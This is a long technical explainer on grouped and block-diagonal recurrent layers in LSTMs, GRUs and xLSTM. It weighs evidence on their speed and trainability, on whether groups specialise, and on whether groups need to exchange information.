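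The choice of implementation can affect speed more than the number of heads does. PyTorch's built-in LSTM, which runs on Nvidia's closed-source code and allows only one head, finished in 4.5 hours on H100s, faster than the twelve-head LSTM. Its perplexity was much worse, at 25.8, even though it should have computed the same thing as the one-head LSTM in the table. Pöppel and colleagues could not explain the difference and recommended investigating it.

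This discrepancy also casts some doubt on how much exponential gating helps. In the original xLSTM experiments, on models of roughly 400 to 500 million parameters, changing the cell from an LSTM to an sLSTM lowered perplexity from 26.0 to 17.7. In the FlashRNN comparison, where both cells ran in the same software, the same change lowered it by only 0.8 with one head and 0.5 with twelve.

### Computing all the steps at once

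A recurrent layer with heads still has to go through the text in order, and the Transformer in the table trained in about half the time of the twelve-head LSTM on H100s. Some researchers have therefore tried to compute all the time steps together. Block-diagonal matrices also help with this, but for a different reason.

Danieli and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter diagonal LSTM, treat all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations. They start with a guess and correct it using Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equations around the current guess. Three rounds of correction were enough for their networks. The method was up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program.

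Each round multiplies together many matrices that describe how one hidden state depends on the one before. In a simple dense layer of $N$ units, multiplying two of these takes about $N^3$ multiplications. With $K$ groups, the matrices are block-diagonal and the cost falls to

$$K \times \left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^3 = \frac{N^3}{K^2}.$$

Grouping reduces multiplications even more than it reduces storage, because the number of weights falls only by a factor of $K$. For 768 units, a dense layer needs about 453 million multiplications, 12 groups need 3.1 million, and a diagonal layer needs 768.

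Danieli and colleagues chose the diagonal version. Mishra and colleagues object that this removes all mixing between units within the recurrence and so substantially limits what the network can compute. They add that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need, and that running the steps in order may be faster.

Small groups look like a reasonable compromise, at least for linear networks, which don't need the repeated corrections. Dubinin and colleagues timed networks of about a million parameters on sequences of 4,096 steps. One training step took 4.0 milliseconds with single-unit blocks, 4.5 with blocks of four and 6.4 with blocks of eight, compared with 89.2 for an LSTM.

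*xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, 7-billion-parameter xLSTM with eight heads, none of which has a recurrent matrix. The model uses only xLSTM's second cell, the mLSTM, which stores its memory as a matrix and has no weights from one hidden state to the next, so the GPU can process a whole sequence in parallel. In the 2024 experiments, adding sLSTM blocks had made almost no difference to perplexity. Models of about 400 million parameters reached 13.43 with mLSTM blocks alone and 13.48 when one block in eight was an sLSTM.

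They also replaced some small block-diagonal matrices in the mLSTM's input stage with dense ones, because the small multiplications left much of the GPU idle. Input weights don't depend on the previous hidden state, so a GPU can efficiently apply them to every time step in one large multiplication. Splitting that multiplication into small pieces can add more time than it saves. Heads are more useful inside the recurrence, where the steps must run one after another anyway.

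Removing the recurrent weights can make a network worse at tasks in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. One example is the parity task, scored from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. On sequences longer than those in training, a network of sLSTM blocks scored 1.0, while a network of mLSTM blocks, which have no recurrent weights, scored 0.04.

### Why small blocks can be easier to train

Small blocks may help a network learn as well as run faster. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, trained linear networks to imitate a randomly generated linear network with 10 hidden units and a long memory. A dense network with 64 units did this badly. The results improved greatly when they used 128 units in blocks of two, even though this reduced the recurrent matrix from 4,096 weights to 256. Blocks of four were also small enough to work.

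A smaller matrix can't compute more than a dense one, so Zucchet and Orvieto looked for the cause in the training process. They began with a single linear unit, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $\lambda$ sets how long the unit remembers. Training uses the same $\lambda$ at every step, so a small change to it affects the hidden state many times over. For random, unrelated inputs of variance 1, the average squared effect is

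$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

At $\lambda$ = 0.9 this is about 264, and at $\lambda$ = 0.99 it is about 251,000. A unit with a long memory therefore needs very small adjustments, or training overshoots. The problem exists even when the network is stable and the error signals don't blow up.

Adam, the algorithm used to train most modern networks, gives every weight its own step size. In a diagonal network, each $\lambda$ is a separate weight, so Adam can take tiny steps on the sensitive ones and larger steps on the rest. In a dense matrix, nearly every weight affects the memory length of the whole network, so the sensitivity is spread over all the weights and Adam has to take small steps on all of them.

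Zucchet and Orvieto checked this on networks with four hidden units by measuring how sharply the error curved in different directions around the trained solution. The dense and diagonal networks had almost equally steep directions, but in the diagonal network each steep direction involved only a few weights. Adam's step sizes were larger in the diagonal network, as the explanation predicts. The explanation plausibly extends to blocks of two or four, but they did not make this detailed comparison for blocks.

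An LSTM may have less to gain. Its memory already changes unit by unit, with the forget gate acting as $\lambda$, and its recurrent matrices affect it only through the gates and the candidate. Zucchet and Orvieto found that the GRU, which has a similar design, behaves almost like a diagonal network at the start of training. That would fit the FlashRNN results, in which twelve heads sped up training but did not improve perplexity.

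Where the benefit occurs, it doesn't require the blocks to divide up the task. Adam needs each weight to have a mostly separate effect on the error, and two blocks can meet that condition even if they carry overlapping information. It does help if the blocks remember over different spans, since Zucchet and Orvieto show that the effects become harder to separate when many units have similar memory lengths. But this difference is much weaker than specialization, because two blocks could follow the same feature of a text over different spans.

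### When a block is too small

If small blocks are faster and easier to train, the obvious choice would be to make them as small as possible. The shuffling task sets a limit, and Dubinin and colleagues located it by measuring their linear network's accuracy at several block sizes:

| Network | Three objects | Four objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 1 | 56% | 34% | 22% |
| Blocks of 2 | 100% | 70% | 34% |
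| Blocks of 3 | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Blocks of 4 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Blocks of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba2 | 66% | 43% | 26% |

The training sets had 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples respectively. The block size needed for a perfect score rises with the number of objects but doesn't always equal it. Blocks of two were enough for three objects, and blocks of three for four.

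With less training data, the block size needed to solve the task exactly matched the number of objects. Given 250 examples with three objects, blocks of two scored 49% and blocks of three scored 100%. Given 3,000 examples with four objects, blocks of three scored 43% and blocks of four scored 100%. The LSTM, which had solved both versions with more data, scored only 32% and 37%. A block large enough for the task can therefore work better than a fully dense layer, perhaps because the network has fewer irrelevant connections to rule out.

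In separate tests of copying, recall and compression, Dubinin and colleagues found that block size mattered more than the total number of units. They widened their networks to as many as 6,144 units, but adding blocks did not make up for blocks that were too small.

This limit hardly shows up in ordinary language modeling. Dubinin and colleagues trained models of about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity was 20.7 with single units, 19.8 with blocks of two, 20.4 with blocks of four and 20.5 with blocks of eight. The LSTM, which had a perfect score on the shuffling task, had the worst perplexity, at 31.6. Dubinin and colleagues explain these results by arguing that predicting web text mostly involves finding and reusing earlier material, and that few words depend on tracking a changing state.

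The near-equal perplexities of the one-head and twelve-head LSTMs are therefore weak evidence that the two can do the same computations. Heads of 64 units can store far more than blocks of five, so they may well be large enough for most of the tracking that text requires. But they could fail at a task that needs more than 64 units to interact at every step, and such failures could have little effect on the average prediction.

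## The view that groups learn separate features

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg postulate that some parts of an LSTM layer's input and hidden state "can be thought of as independent feature groups". If so, the zeros in a block-diagonal matrix remove only connections that the network hardly needs, and each group can track its own features through the text. Grouping makes the LSTM smaller and faster regardless of what the groups learn.

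In their four-group language model, the first group of the first layer receives the first 256 of the 1,024 numbers that represent the current word, the second group receives the next 256, and so on. These positions have no meaning before training, but the network learns its word vectors together with its other weights, so it could end up encoding, say, grammatical number in the first quarter and subject matter in the third. The postulate is best read as a guess that training will produce such an arrangement.

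Kuchaiev and Ginsburg add that a G-LSTM only looks like an ensemble (a set of complete models that average their predictions). Each group receives a different part of the input, which they assume to be independent of the rest, while the members of an ensemble normally all receive the same input. The G-LSTM also concatenates its groups' outputs instead of merging them into one prediction, so each group's result keeps its own place in the vector.

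The difference in outputs is smaller than it looks. Take a top layer with $K$ groups and no projection, whose output layer multiplies the hidden state by a dense matrix $V$ to get a score for every word. Cutting $V$ into matching pieces gives

$$V h_t = V^1 h_t^1 + V^2 h_t^2 + \dots + V^K h_t^K.$$

Each term is a full set of word scores computed from one group. Some ensembles average their members' scores, and adding the terms gives the same result multiplied by $K$. Concatenation therefore keeps the groups separate only until the next dense layer. The difference in inputs is more substantial.

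### Four groups below eight

If groups do hold separate features, a network might use a few broad groups in its lower layer and more, narrower groups in the layer above. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg tried four groups in the first layer and eight in the second. This would form a tree in which each lower group feeds two upper ones, but their model's undivided projection mixes the lower groups' outputs before they reach the second layer.

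They trained this network and the ordinary four-group one for a week each on four GPUs. In the first version of the paper, before they found the error in their setup, they reported a perplexity of 28.47 for the stacked network and 29.09 for the ordinary one. In the final version they call the two results only "very similar", though they still say the stacked network had the better perplexity.

They suggested that such stacks might learn different levels of abstraction, and left the idea for future research. Perplexity could not have shown whether they do, because the stacked network ran faster, and a small advantage after a week of training might only mean that it had trained on more text. Testing the idea would require comparing what the groups in each layer respond to.

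### AlexNet's two halves

The strongest evidence for this view comes from image recognition, where Kuchaiev and Ginsburg got the idea of groups. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across an image) and three dense ones. A single GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the filters evenly between two. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from filters on their own GPU, while those in the third layer take input from both.

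The first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' image network has 96 filters, 48 on each GPU, and each filter covers an 11-by-11-pixel patch. After training, the filters on one GPU were largely insensitive to color, while those on the other responded largely to particular colors. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, though which GPU had the color filters could change.

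Both halves received the same full-color images and trained on the same error signal, so neither the data nor the training objective assigned color to one of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the split to the restricted connections. A second-layer filter can combine only the 48 first-layer filters on its own GPU, so it is useful for filters that work together to be on the same GPU.

The postulate would predict this kind of split in an LSTM, and here it happened without separate inputs. But Krizhevsky and colleagues judged the split by looking at pictures of the filters. They did not remove one half to see which images the network then misclassified, so they showed that the halves hold different features but not what each half contributes to recognition.

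### How consistent the effect is

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, looked for the same effect in more networks. They define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily cannot access information in parallel parts of the network. They found that AlexNet's color split extended to its second layer and recurred when the network was trained again. The split also appeared in other architectures whose first few layers had two branches, including when those networks were trained on Places, a different photograph dataset.

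The effect is much weaker in AlexNet's later layers. There, Voss and colleagues saw what looked like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each in one branch or the other, rather than one overall split. They were not confident that these clusters were more than patterns in noise.

The clearest later examples come from InceptionV1, an image network in which most layers have four branches of unequal size. In one layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contains all nine detectors that distinguish color from black and white. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contains all 30 detectors for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. If each detector had landed in a branch at random, the probability of the second result would be at most

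$$\left(\frac{96}{480}\right)^{30} \approx 10^{-21}.$$

Chance clearly doesn't explain the specialization, but branching may not be its only cause. These branches have 5 by 5 filters, while their neighbors have 3 by 3 or 1 by 1 filters, and wider filters may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features, so filter width can't explain why color detectors are concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch of one layer and curve detectors in the 5 by 5 branch of the next.

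Later evidence makes this answer less convincing. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined five later layers with a method for breaking a layer's activity into interpretable features, and found specialization in all five. Across layers, similar features tended to occur in branches with the same filter width, as one would expect if width strongly influenced specialization. The groups of an LSTM normally have the same size and use the same equations, so they have no such built-in difference.

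Branches can also separate features in networks that generate images. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) reports that such branched networks naturally split pictures of animals into meaningful channels, such as fur.

### Why branches might specialize

Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in training. If the first layer of one branch happens to have slightly more color filters than that of the other, the branch's second layer can build better color features, which makes further color filters in the first layer more useful.

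They also considered whether branches only bring out a division that ordinary networks already have. To test this, they looked for the main factors in how strongly filters connect between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The largest factor separated color from black and white, and the second appeared to be the fineness of detail. This suggested that a network with four branches would divide by detail as well as by color. They trained one, and its branches divided roughly into fine black-and-white detail, medium detail mostly in black and white, medium detail in color, and coarse color.

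If the feedback explanation is right, the groups in an LSTM might be more prone to specialize than the two halves of AlexNet. AlexNet's halves are separate for only two layers before they exchange information in the third. A recurrent group builds on its own earlier features at every time step, so a small initial difference between groups can grow over many steps.

However, the feedback works only if the recurrent weights between units matter, and in an LSTM they may not matter much, since the diagonal LSTM did as well as the dense one on the Penn Treebank. If units hardly depend on each other's past values, it makes little difference which units share a group, so training does little to put related units together.

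It's also unclear how features would naturally divide among an LSTM's groups. Color and brightness separate even in networks without branches, but nobody seems to have shown a similar division in the recurrent weights of a dense LSTM language model. Researchers could look for one using Voss and colleagues' weight analysis. If the units split clearly into sets with recognizable functions, the groups in a grouped LSTM could adopt the same division.

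### The claim about xLSTM heads

The same idea appears in recent work on heads. In *xLSTM-Mixer*, Kraus, Divo and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting network from sLSTM blocks. It forecasts several related quantities together, such as the 21 measurements in a weather dataset. Its recurrent layers step through the quantities instead of through time, and each token (the vector they read at one step) represents one quantity's whole time series.

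Kraus and colleagues write that block-diagonal recurrence "permits specialization of the individual heads" to patterns in their own sections of the token, but they do not measure whether the heads specialize. They tune the number of heads, choosing from 4, 8, 16 and 32, and say that a high number was crucial for good forecasts. In their other analyses, which concern the whole network, they swap or remove entire components and trace which input quantities influence which forecasts.

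Some details of the design count against the claim. A dense layer produces each token, so the token's sections have no meaning before training. Kraus and colleagues also describe input weights that act across the entire token, so every head would have access to every section. However, the original sLSTM block also divides the input weights, and they used its published software, so their trained heads may have been more separate than the description implies. In one passage, they describe running the same weights over a second copy of each token with its numbers in reverse order. The first head would then also process the last head's section, making it less likely to specialize in either.

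Papers from 2025 or 2026 that measure what individual sLSTM heads learn are hard to find. For now, the claim that groups learn separate features is a plausible guess based on what the wiring allows.

### Different outputs without a division of labor

The main objection to this view is that groups can become different without learning separate features. All the groups train on one shared loss, the error of the whole network's prediction, and differences between groups can reduce that loss even when they carry no extra information.

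Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, showed how this happens in ensembles. They compared independent training, in which each network minimizes its own error, with joint training, in which the networks together minimize the error of their average prediction. For $M$ networks with predictions $f_j$, average prediction $\bar f$ and correct answer $y$, the squared errors satisfy

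$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(f_j - \bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their diversity, which is how far their predictions spread around their average. Joint training minimizes the ensemble's error, so it favors greater diversity among the members as well as lower average error.

Networks can easily be made to disagree without changing the information they contain. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two networks both predict 9. Their average is 9, the squared error of that average is 1, and the diversity is 0. If one network then adds 5 to all its predictions and the other subtracts 5, they predict 14 and 4. The average is still 9 and its squared error is still 1, but the diversity is now 25. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

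An ensemble of five small image classifiers (ResNet-18 networks) labeled 68.10% of ImageNet test images correctly when the networks were trained independently and 62.74% when they were trained jointly. Independent training gave higher accuracy with all eight network designs tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

They looked for the cause in regression experiments on four tabular datasets. Diversity rose sharply as training approached fully joint training. Subtracting each network's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity. Dropping some of the networks at test time harmed jointly trained ensembles much more than independently trained ones.

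A large rise in error after removing a group from an LSTM doesn't show that the group had a distinct function. In the example above, removing one network changes the prediction from 9 to 14 and removing the other changes it to 4, even though the remaining network has all the information. Removing a group would give better evidence of specialization if it harmed one kind of prediction, such as closing quotation marks, and barely affected the others. Replacing the group's output with its average value, instead of zero, would also keep constant offsets from distorting the result.

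The comparison with ensembles is limited because each network in an ensemble is meant to predict the answer by itself, so a poor individual score suggests a problem. An LSTM group isn't meant to do this, and a group that specialized would also predict badly alone. The ensemble results show that differences between groups are weak evidence of specialization, but not that groups fail to specialize.

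Parts of a network can compute different things without each learning a separate feature. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) mathematically analyzes attention heads in a simplified model. With three underlying features, heads using the standard softmax function learned the eight possible combinations of all three, with a plus or minus sign on each feature, so the heads differed but none isolated a single feature. Under a variant called B-softmax, the heads tended to learn one feature each. Attention heads are not recurrent groups, but if an LSTM's groups mixed features in a similar way, no one could understand the LSTM by matching each group to one feature.

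### Separate inputs and small groups

A defender of the postulate can reply that the ensemble experiments made duplication easy, because every network received the whole input and was large enough to attempt the whole task. In a G-LSTM, each group receives only a slice of the input and has only a fraction of the cells, so the groups have less opportunity to learn the same features.

Separate slices help only if they contain different information, and in the first layer all of them come from the same word. Twenty binary values can distinguish $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 words, more than the roughly 793,000 in Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's vocabulary, so a slice of 256 numbers can easily identify the word. All four groups could therefore receive enough information to identify it, and the network would still have to learn to store different information about it in each group.

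The argument from size is stronger. When a group is too small to store everything the task requires, duplicating another group's features wastes scarce units. This fits Voss and colleagues' observation that specialization is clearest in branches that make up a small part of their layer, as well as the result of Demeester and colleagues' memorization test.

Group size varies widely between networks. An sLSTM head may have only 64 units, while each group in Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's four-group model has 2,048 cells. That is more than an entire 1,150-unit layer of the Penn Treebank models, so a single group could probably do much of the text prediction by itself.

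## The view that groups must exchange information

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Sequence Learning with Group Recurrent Networks*, criticized Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's group LSTM for assuming that the groups' features are independent. They objected that if the features of a text depend on each other, the network needs the connections between groups that this design cuts. Like Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, they wanted to train large networks faster, so they kept the groups but added a step that passes information between them.

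In a sentence that begins "The keys that the man lost", the next word should be "were", not "was", because "keys" is plural. One group of an LSTM might store whether the subject is singular or plural, while another stores whether a relative clause is open. The first group has to keep its value when the network reads "man", which is easy if its gates depend on the second group's state. If the groups are separate, the first group must also track whether a clause is open, or it will overwrite "plural" with "singular". The output layer combines both groups too late to prevent this.

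### Splitting the layer

Gao and colleagues split both the layer's input and its hidden state into $K$ groups, as in the G-LSTM. This again divides the number of weights by $K$. Each group can be an LSTM or any other recurrent layer. Looping over the groups would lose much of the saving, so they compute all the groups in one batched matrix multiplication.

In a stack of such layers, each group receives only the output of the corresponding group in the layer below. The stack therefore amounts to $K$ narrow networks whose outputs are combined only at the output layer.

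One way to reconnect the groups is to put a dense layer after each grouped layer. Gao and colleagues rejected this because it adds $N^2$ weights to a layer of $N$ units. For a simple recurrent layer with as many inputs as units, two groups reduce the weights from $2N^2$ to $N^2$, and the dense layer would bring them back to $2N^2$. The objection is weaker for an LSTM, which has four times as many weights. Two groups reduce its weights from $8N^2$ to $4N^2$, or to $5N^2$ with a dense mixing layer. With 16 groups, though, the mixing layer would have twice as many weights as all the groups together.

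### Rearranging the units

Gao and colleagues instead reorder the units between one grouped computation and the next, which requires no weights. They took the operation from ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network that reorders its channels in the same way.

Take eight units in two groups, with units 1 to 4 in the first group and 5 to 8 in the second. The network first reshapes the vector into a table of $K$ rows and $N/K$ columns, so that each group has its own row. It then transposes the table and reads the numbers off row by row:

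$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&4\\5&6&7&8\end{pmatrix}
\rightarrow
\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\2&6\\3&7\\4&8\end{pmatrix}
\rightarrow
(1,5,2,6,3,7,4,8)
$$

The next computation divides this vector in the middle. The first group receives units 1, 5, 2 and 6, and the second receives units 3, 7, 4 and 8, so each gets two units from each old group. With $K$ groups, if the group size is a multiple of $K$, each new group receives an equal share from every old one, so only $1/K$ of the units it receives come from the corresponding old group.

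Gao and colleagues apply this reordering in two places: between one recurrent layer and the next, and between one time step and the next within a layer. The reordering between time steps changes the recurrence itself. If $\Pi$ is the matrix that carries out the reordering, a simple layer computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + R\,\Pi\, h_{t-1}).$$

$R$ is still block-diagonal, but the product $R\,\Pi$ is not. In the example, units 1 to 4 now depend on the previous values of units 1, 2, 5 and 6, while units 5 to 8 depend on those of units 3, 4, 7 and 8. The layer still lacks half of the 64 possible connections, but it is no longer split into two isolated groups, and signals can spread further over several steps.

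Gao and colleagues explain the method with a simple recurrent layer and don't specify what happens to an LSTM's cell memory. If the network reorders only the hidden state, each stored value stays in the same unit, and other groups can influence it only through the gates and the candidate value. If the network reorders the memory too, most stored values move to a different unit at every step, which would make it hard to assign any group a lasting function.

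### Language modeling, translation and headlines

Gao and colleagues compared two-group networks with published dense ones on the Penn Treebank, all with two LSTM layers of 1,500 units. They repeated the comparison with Bayesian dropout, a method for preventing overfitting, and with word tying, in which the network uses the same table to read and predict words.

| Training method | Dense: parameters | Dense: perplexity | Two groups: parameters | Two groups: perplexity |
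|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66 million | 78.4 | 48 million | 78.6 |
| Bayesian dropout | 66 million | 75.2 | 48 million | 75.8 |
| Word tying | 51 million | 74.3 | 33 million | 73.3 |
| Both | 51 million | 73.2 | 33 million | 71.8 |

The 18 million missing parameters are half of the weights in the two LSTM layers. The grouped networks did about as well as the dense ones, and slightly better with word tying. Gao and colleagues cite earlier papers for the dense results, so small differences in training could explain gaps of this size in either direction.

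They also tried more groups in networks that translate German into English and networks that write headlines for news articles. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a headline shares with a human one. Higher scores are better for both.

| Groups | Translation: recurrent weights | BLEU | Headlines: recurrent weights | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
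| 1 | 6.0 million | 31.03 | 24.1 million | 34.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 million | 31.08 | 17.0 million | 34.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 million | 30.96 | 13.5 million | 34.3 |
| 8 | 3.0 million | 30.73 | 11.8 million | 34.3 |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 30.35 | 10.9 million | 33.8 |

Even 16 groups lowered the scores by only about 2%. The translation network has 256 units per layer, so some of its groups would have had just 16 units. However, not all of the network was grouped. Gao and colleagues mention that in a larger translation network they kept an ordinary LSTM as the first layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the output. The parameter counts suggest that they did the same here. If all the recurrent weights were in groups, 16 groups would leave one sixteenth of them, or about 0.4 million in the translation network, but the actual figure is 2.7 million. The counts fit a network with roughly 2.6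 million ungrouped weights, and those dense weights would have mixed the groups whether or not the network also rearranged them.

The larger network translated English into German. It had four layers in each half and was trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs. With two groups, it had 111 million recurrent weights and a BLEU score of 23.93. With four groups, it had 78 million and scored 23.61. Gao and colleagues did not train a dense version, but Google's translation system, with roughly 160 million recurrent weights, had scored 24.61.

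### Removing the exchange

None of these results shows that the groups needed to exchange information, because all the grouped networks used rearrangement. Gao and colleagues tested that directly on the Penn Treebank by training networks without it:

| Groups | Perplexity without rearrangement | Perplexity with rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 86.6 | 82.6 |

Rearrangement has no weights, so the networks in each row are the same size, and size can't explain the difference of about four points. Each network has only one figure, but when Demeester and colleagues repeated their own training runs on the same text, the standard deviation was 0.3, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference either.

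This is good evidence that exchange helps, but it also suggests that a language model can work fairly well with very little of it. Without rearrangement, the two-group network is effectively two networks with 750 units per layer. Each reads its own half of the word vector, and the two are combined only at the output layer. This network's perplexity was only about four points, or 5%, higher than the dense LSTM's.

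Rearrangement didn't offset the increase in perplexity from adding more groups, either. Going from two groups to four raised perplexity by 4.1 points without rearrangement and by 4.0 points with it. If further splitting raised perplexity mainly by blocking exchange, rearrangement should have helped the four-group network more than the two-group one. The four-group network also has half as many weights in its LSTM layers, and each unit depends directly on fewer others, which may account for the rest of the increase.

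Gao and colleagues removed the rearrangements between layers and between time steps together, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Other results suggest that exchange between layers may be enough for predicting text. In Van Keirsbilck and colleagues' four-group LSTM, the groups within a layer could not exchange information between time steps, but dense input matrices mixed their outputs on the way to the next layer. Its perplexity was slightly lower than the dense network's. The twelve-head LSTM in the FlashRNN experiments, which also had dense layers between its recurrent ones, performed almost as well as the one-head version.

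These comparisons are indirect, because a dense layer can combine features in ways that a fixed reordering can't. Training two more versions of Gao and colleagues' network, each with only one kind of rearrangement, would settle the question for the Penn Treebank, but the answer could well differ for a task such as tracking shuffled objects.

### Grouped layers for cleaning up speech

Researchers in speech enhancement, the removal of background noise from recordings, adopted the method quickly. Their networks often have to run on phones or hearing aids, where memory and computing power are limited.

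Tan and Wang, in *Complex Spectral Mapping with a Convolutional Recurrent Network for Monaural Speech Enhancement* (2019), used two grouped LSTM layers of 1,024 units between a convolutional encoder and decoder. They trained the network on about 500 hours of noisy speech. At the highest noise level they tested, where the noise was stronger than the speech (−5 decibels), the results were:

| Groups | Parameters | Intelligibility (STOI) | Quality (PESQ) |
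|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed recording | – | 57.94% | 1.51 |
| 1 | 17.45 million | 80.12% | 2.19 |
| 2 | 9.06 million | 80.14% | 2.17 |
| 4 | 4.87 million | 80.01% | 2.18 |
| 8 | 2.77 million | 78.63% | 2.15 |

Four groups cut the parameters by 72% with almost no loss in performance, while eight groups did slightly worse. The same researchers later added gates to the convolutional layers and reported similar scores for one, two, four and eight groups (Tan and Wang, 2019, *Learning Complex Spectral Mapping With Gated Convolutional Recurrent Networks*).

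In both papers, Tan and Wang describe rearrangement only between successive recurrent layers. With two LSTM layers, the groups exchange information only between the two layers, and within each layer they process the whole recording separately. The good scores support the idea that exchange between time steps is often unnecessary. But Tan and Wang did not test a version without rearrangement. The convolutional decoder can also combine features from different groups, so the network might have done just as well without rearrangement.

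Rong, Sun and colleagues, in *GTCRN* (2024), describe a much smaller speech enhancement model, with just 23,700 parameters. Its recurrent part uses GRUs in two groups. They tested removing its frequency features and its attention mechanism, but not preventing the groups from exchanging information.

According to the project's notes, copied in biglinux's *GTCRN*, the developers dropped the rearrangement layer because it can make the model "unstreamable", meaning unable to process sound as it arrives. Instead, they let the dense layer after the GRUs mix the groups. The notes don't explain why rearrangement could prevent streaming. A fixed reordering needs no future sound, so the problem probably lies in the implementation.

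Gao and colleagues had rejected this kind of layer as too resource-intensive, but the resources it needs depend on its width. In a 2025 two-microphone version of the network, the encoder outputs 16 channels, and a dense layer that mixes them has only 256 weights. A dense layer for 1,500 units would have 2.25 million.

*A Lightweight Hybrid Dual Channel Speech Enhancement System under Low-SNR Conditions* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the two-microphone version, still describes a rearrangement layer after the two groups. Its experiments vary the inputs, the way the network filters the recording, and the number of encoders, but not the exchange between groups. *UL-UNAS* (2025), which builds on GTCRN, presents the grouping simply as a way to reduce computation.

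### A setting that does not turn the exchange off

The open-source speech toolkit ESPnet includes a grouped LSTM and cites Gao and colleagues as its source. According to the documentation, the LSTM has two groups and two layers by default, with rearrangement turned off. With these settings, it looks like two nearly separate networks, which would make it convenient to study one group at a time.

However, the code mixes the groups. After the first layer, it stacks the groups' outputs along a new last axis and flattens the result. For eight units in two groups, this produces the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8, the same as Gao and colleagues' rearrangement. The second layer cuts this vector in half, so each of its groups receives units from both groups below. Switching the setting on reorders the units again, into 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, but each half still contains units from both groups.

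ESPnet also applies layer normalization across the whole hidden vector, so a change in one group slightly affects the values the other passes on. Both settings therefore mix the groups, but in different ways, and comparing them would not isolate the value of exchange. To keep the groups separate, a researcher would have to concatenate their outputs in the original order and normalize each group by itself.

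Neither the stacking nor the normalization feeds back into the recurrence of the same layer, so each first-layer group still processes the sequence using only its own previous states and its own slice of the input.

### Dreamer's eight blocks

The algorithm DreamerV3 mixes its groups inside the recurrence. It learns to play games and control simulated robots by practicing in a model it builds of its surroundings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested it on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons.

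The part of the model that carries memory from step to step is a GRU whose recurrent weights form eight diagonal blocks. Hafner and colleagues cite Van Keirsbilck and colleagues for the design and give the usual reason for it, which is to have many memory units without a quadratic increase in parameters and computation. In their version with 200 million parameters, the GRU has 8,192 units, or 1,024 per block. A GRU normally has three recurrent matrices, so with dense matrices it would need

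$$3 \times 8{,}192^2 = 201{,}326{,}592$$

recurrent weights, more than the entire model has. Eight blocks reduce this to about 25 million.

At each step, the GRU receives an embedding (a learned linear summary) of the current observation, the last action and the recurrent state. The embedding includes the recurrent state "to allow mixing between blocks", according to the methods section. The version published in Nature in 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, uses the same wording. Each block's next state can therefore depend on the previous state of all eight blocks, even though the recurrent matrix has no weights between them.

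The result resembles a G-LSTM combined with an F-LSTM. Units in the same block affect each other through the block's own weights, while units in different blocks do so through the summary, which can be much narrower than the full state. If the summary has 1,024 numbers, the width of the model's other layers, computing it from the recurrent state takes about 8.4 million weights, compared with 67 million for a single dense recurrent matrix. Unlike a fixed reordering, the summary is computed with trainable weights, so training can determine what the blocks exchange.

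Hafner and colleagues don't report how well Dreamer works without this mixing. They tested the effects of removing several techniques for stable training, blocking some of the learning signals, and varying the model's size, but they always used eight blocks. The design shows that they considered exchange worthwhile, but not how much the blocks depend on it.

### Why exchange makes separate functions less likely

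The better groups exchange information, the less reason there is to expect each to have one function. In Voss and colleagues' explanation of branch specialization, related features end up in the same branch because the next layer of that branch can't use features from other branches. Exchange between groups weakens this effect. If every group can use the output of a unit that tracks quotation marks, the unit is about equally useful in any group, so there is little reason to expect training to put it in the same group as other units that deal with punctuation.

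Exchange can also reduce the need for duplication. In the example of the keys, two separate groups would both have to track the relative clause, while connected groups could share one record of it. A network with good exchange might therefore have more specialized units than a network of isolated groups, but the units for any one job might be scattered across several groups. To understand such a network, a researcher would have to look for sets of cooperating units, which might not match the groups.

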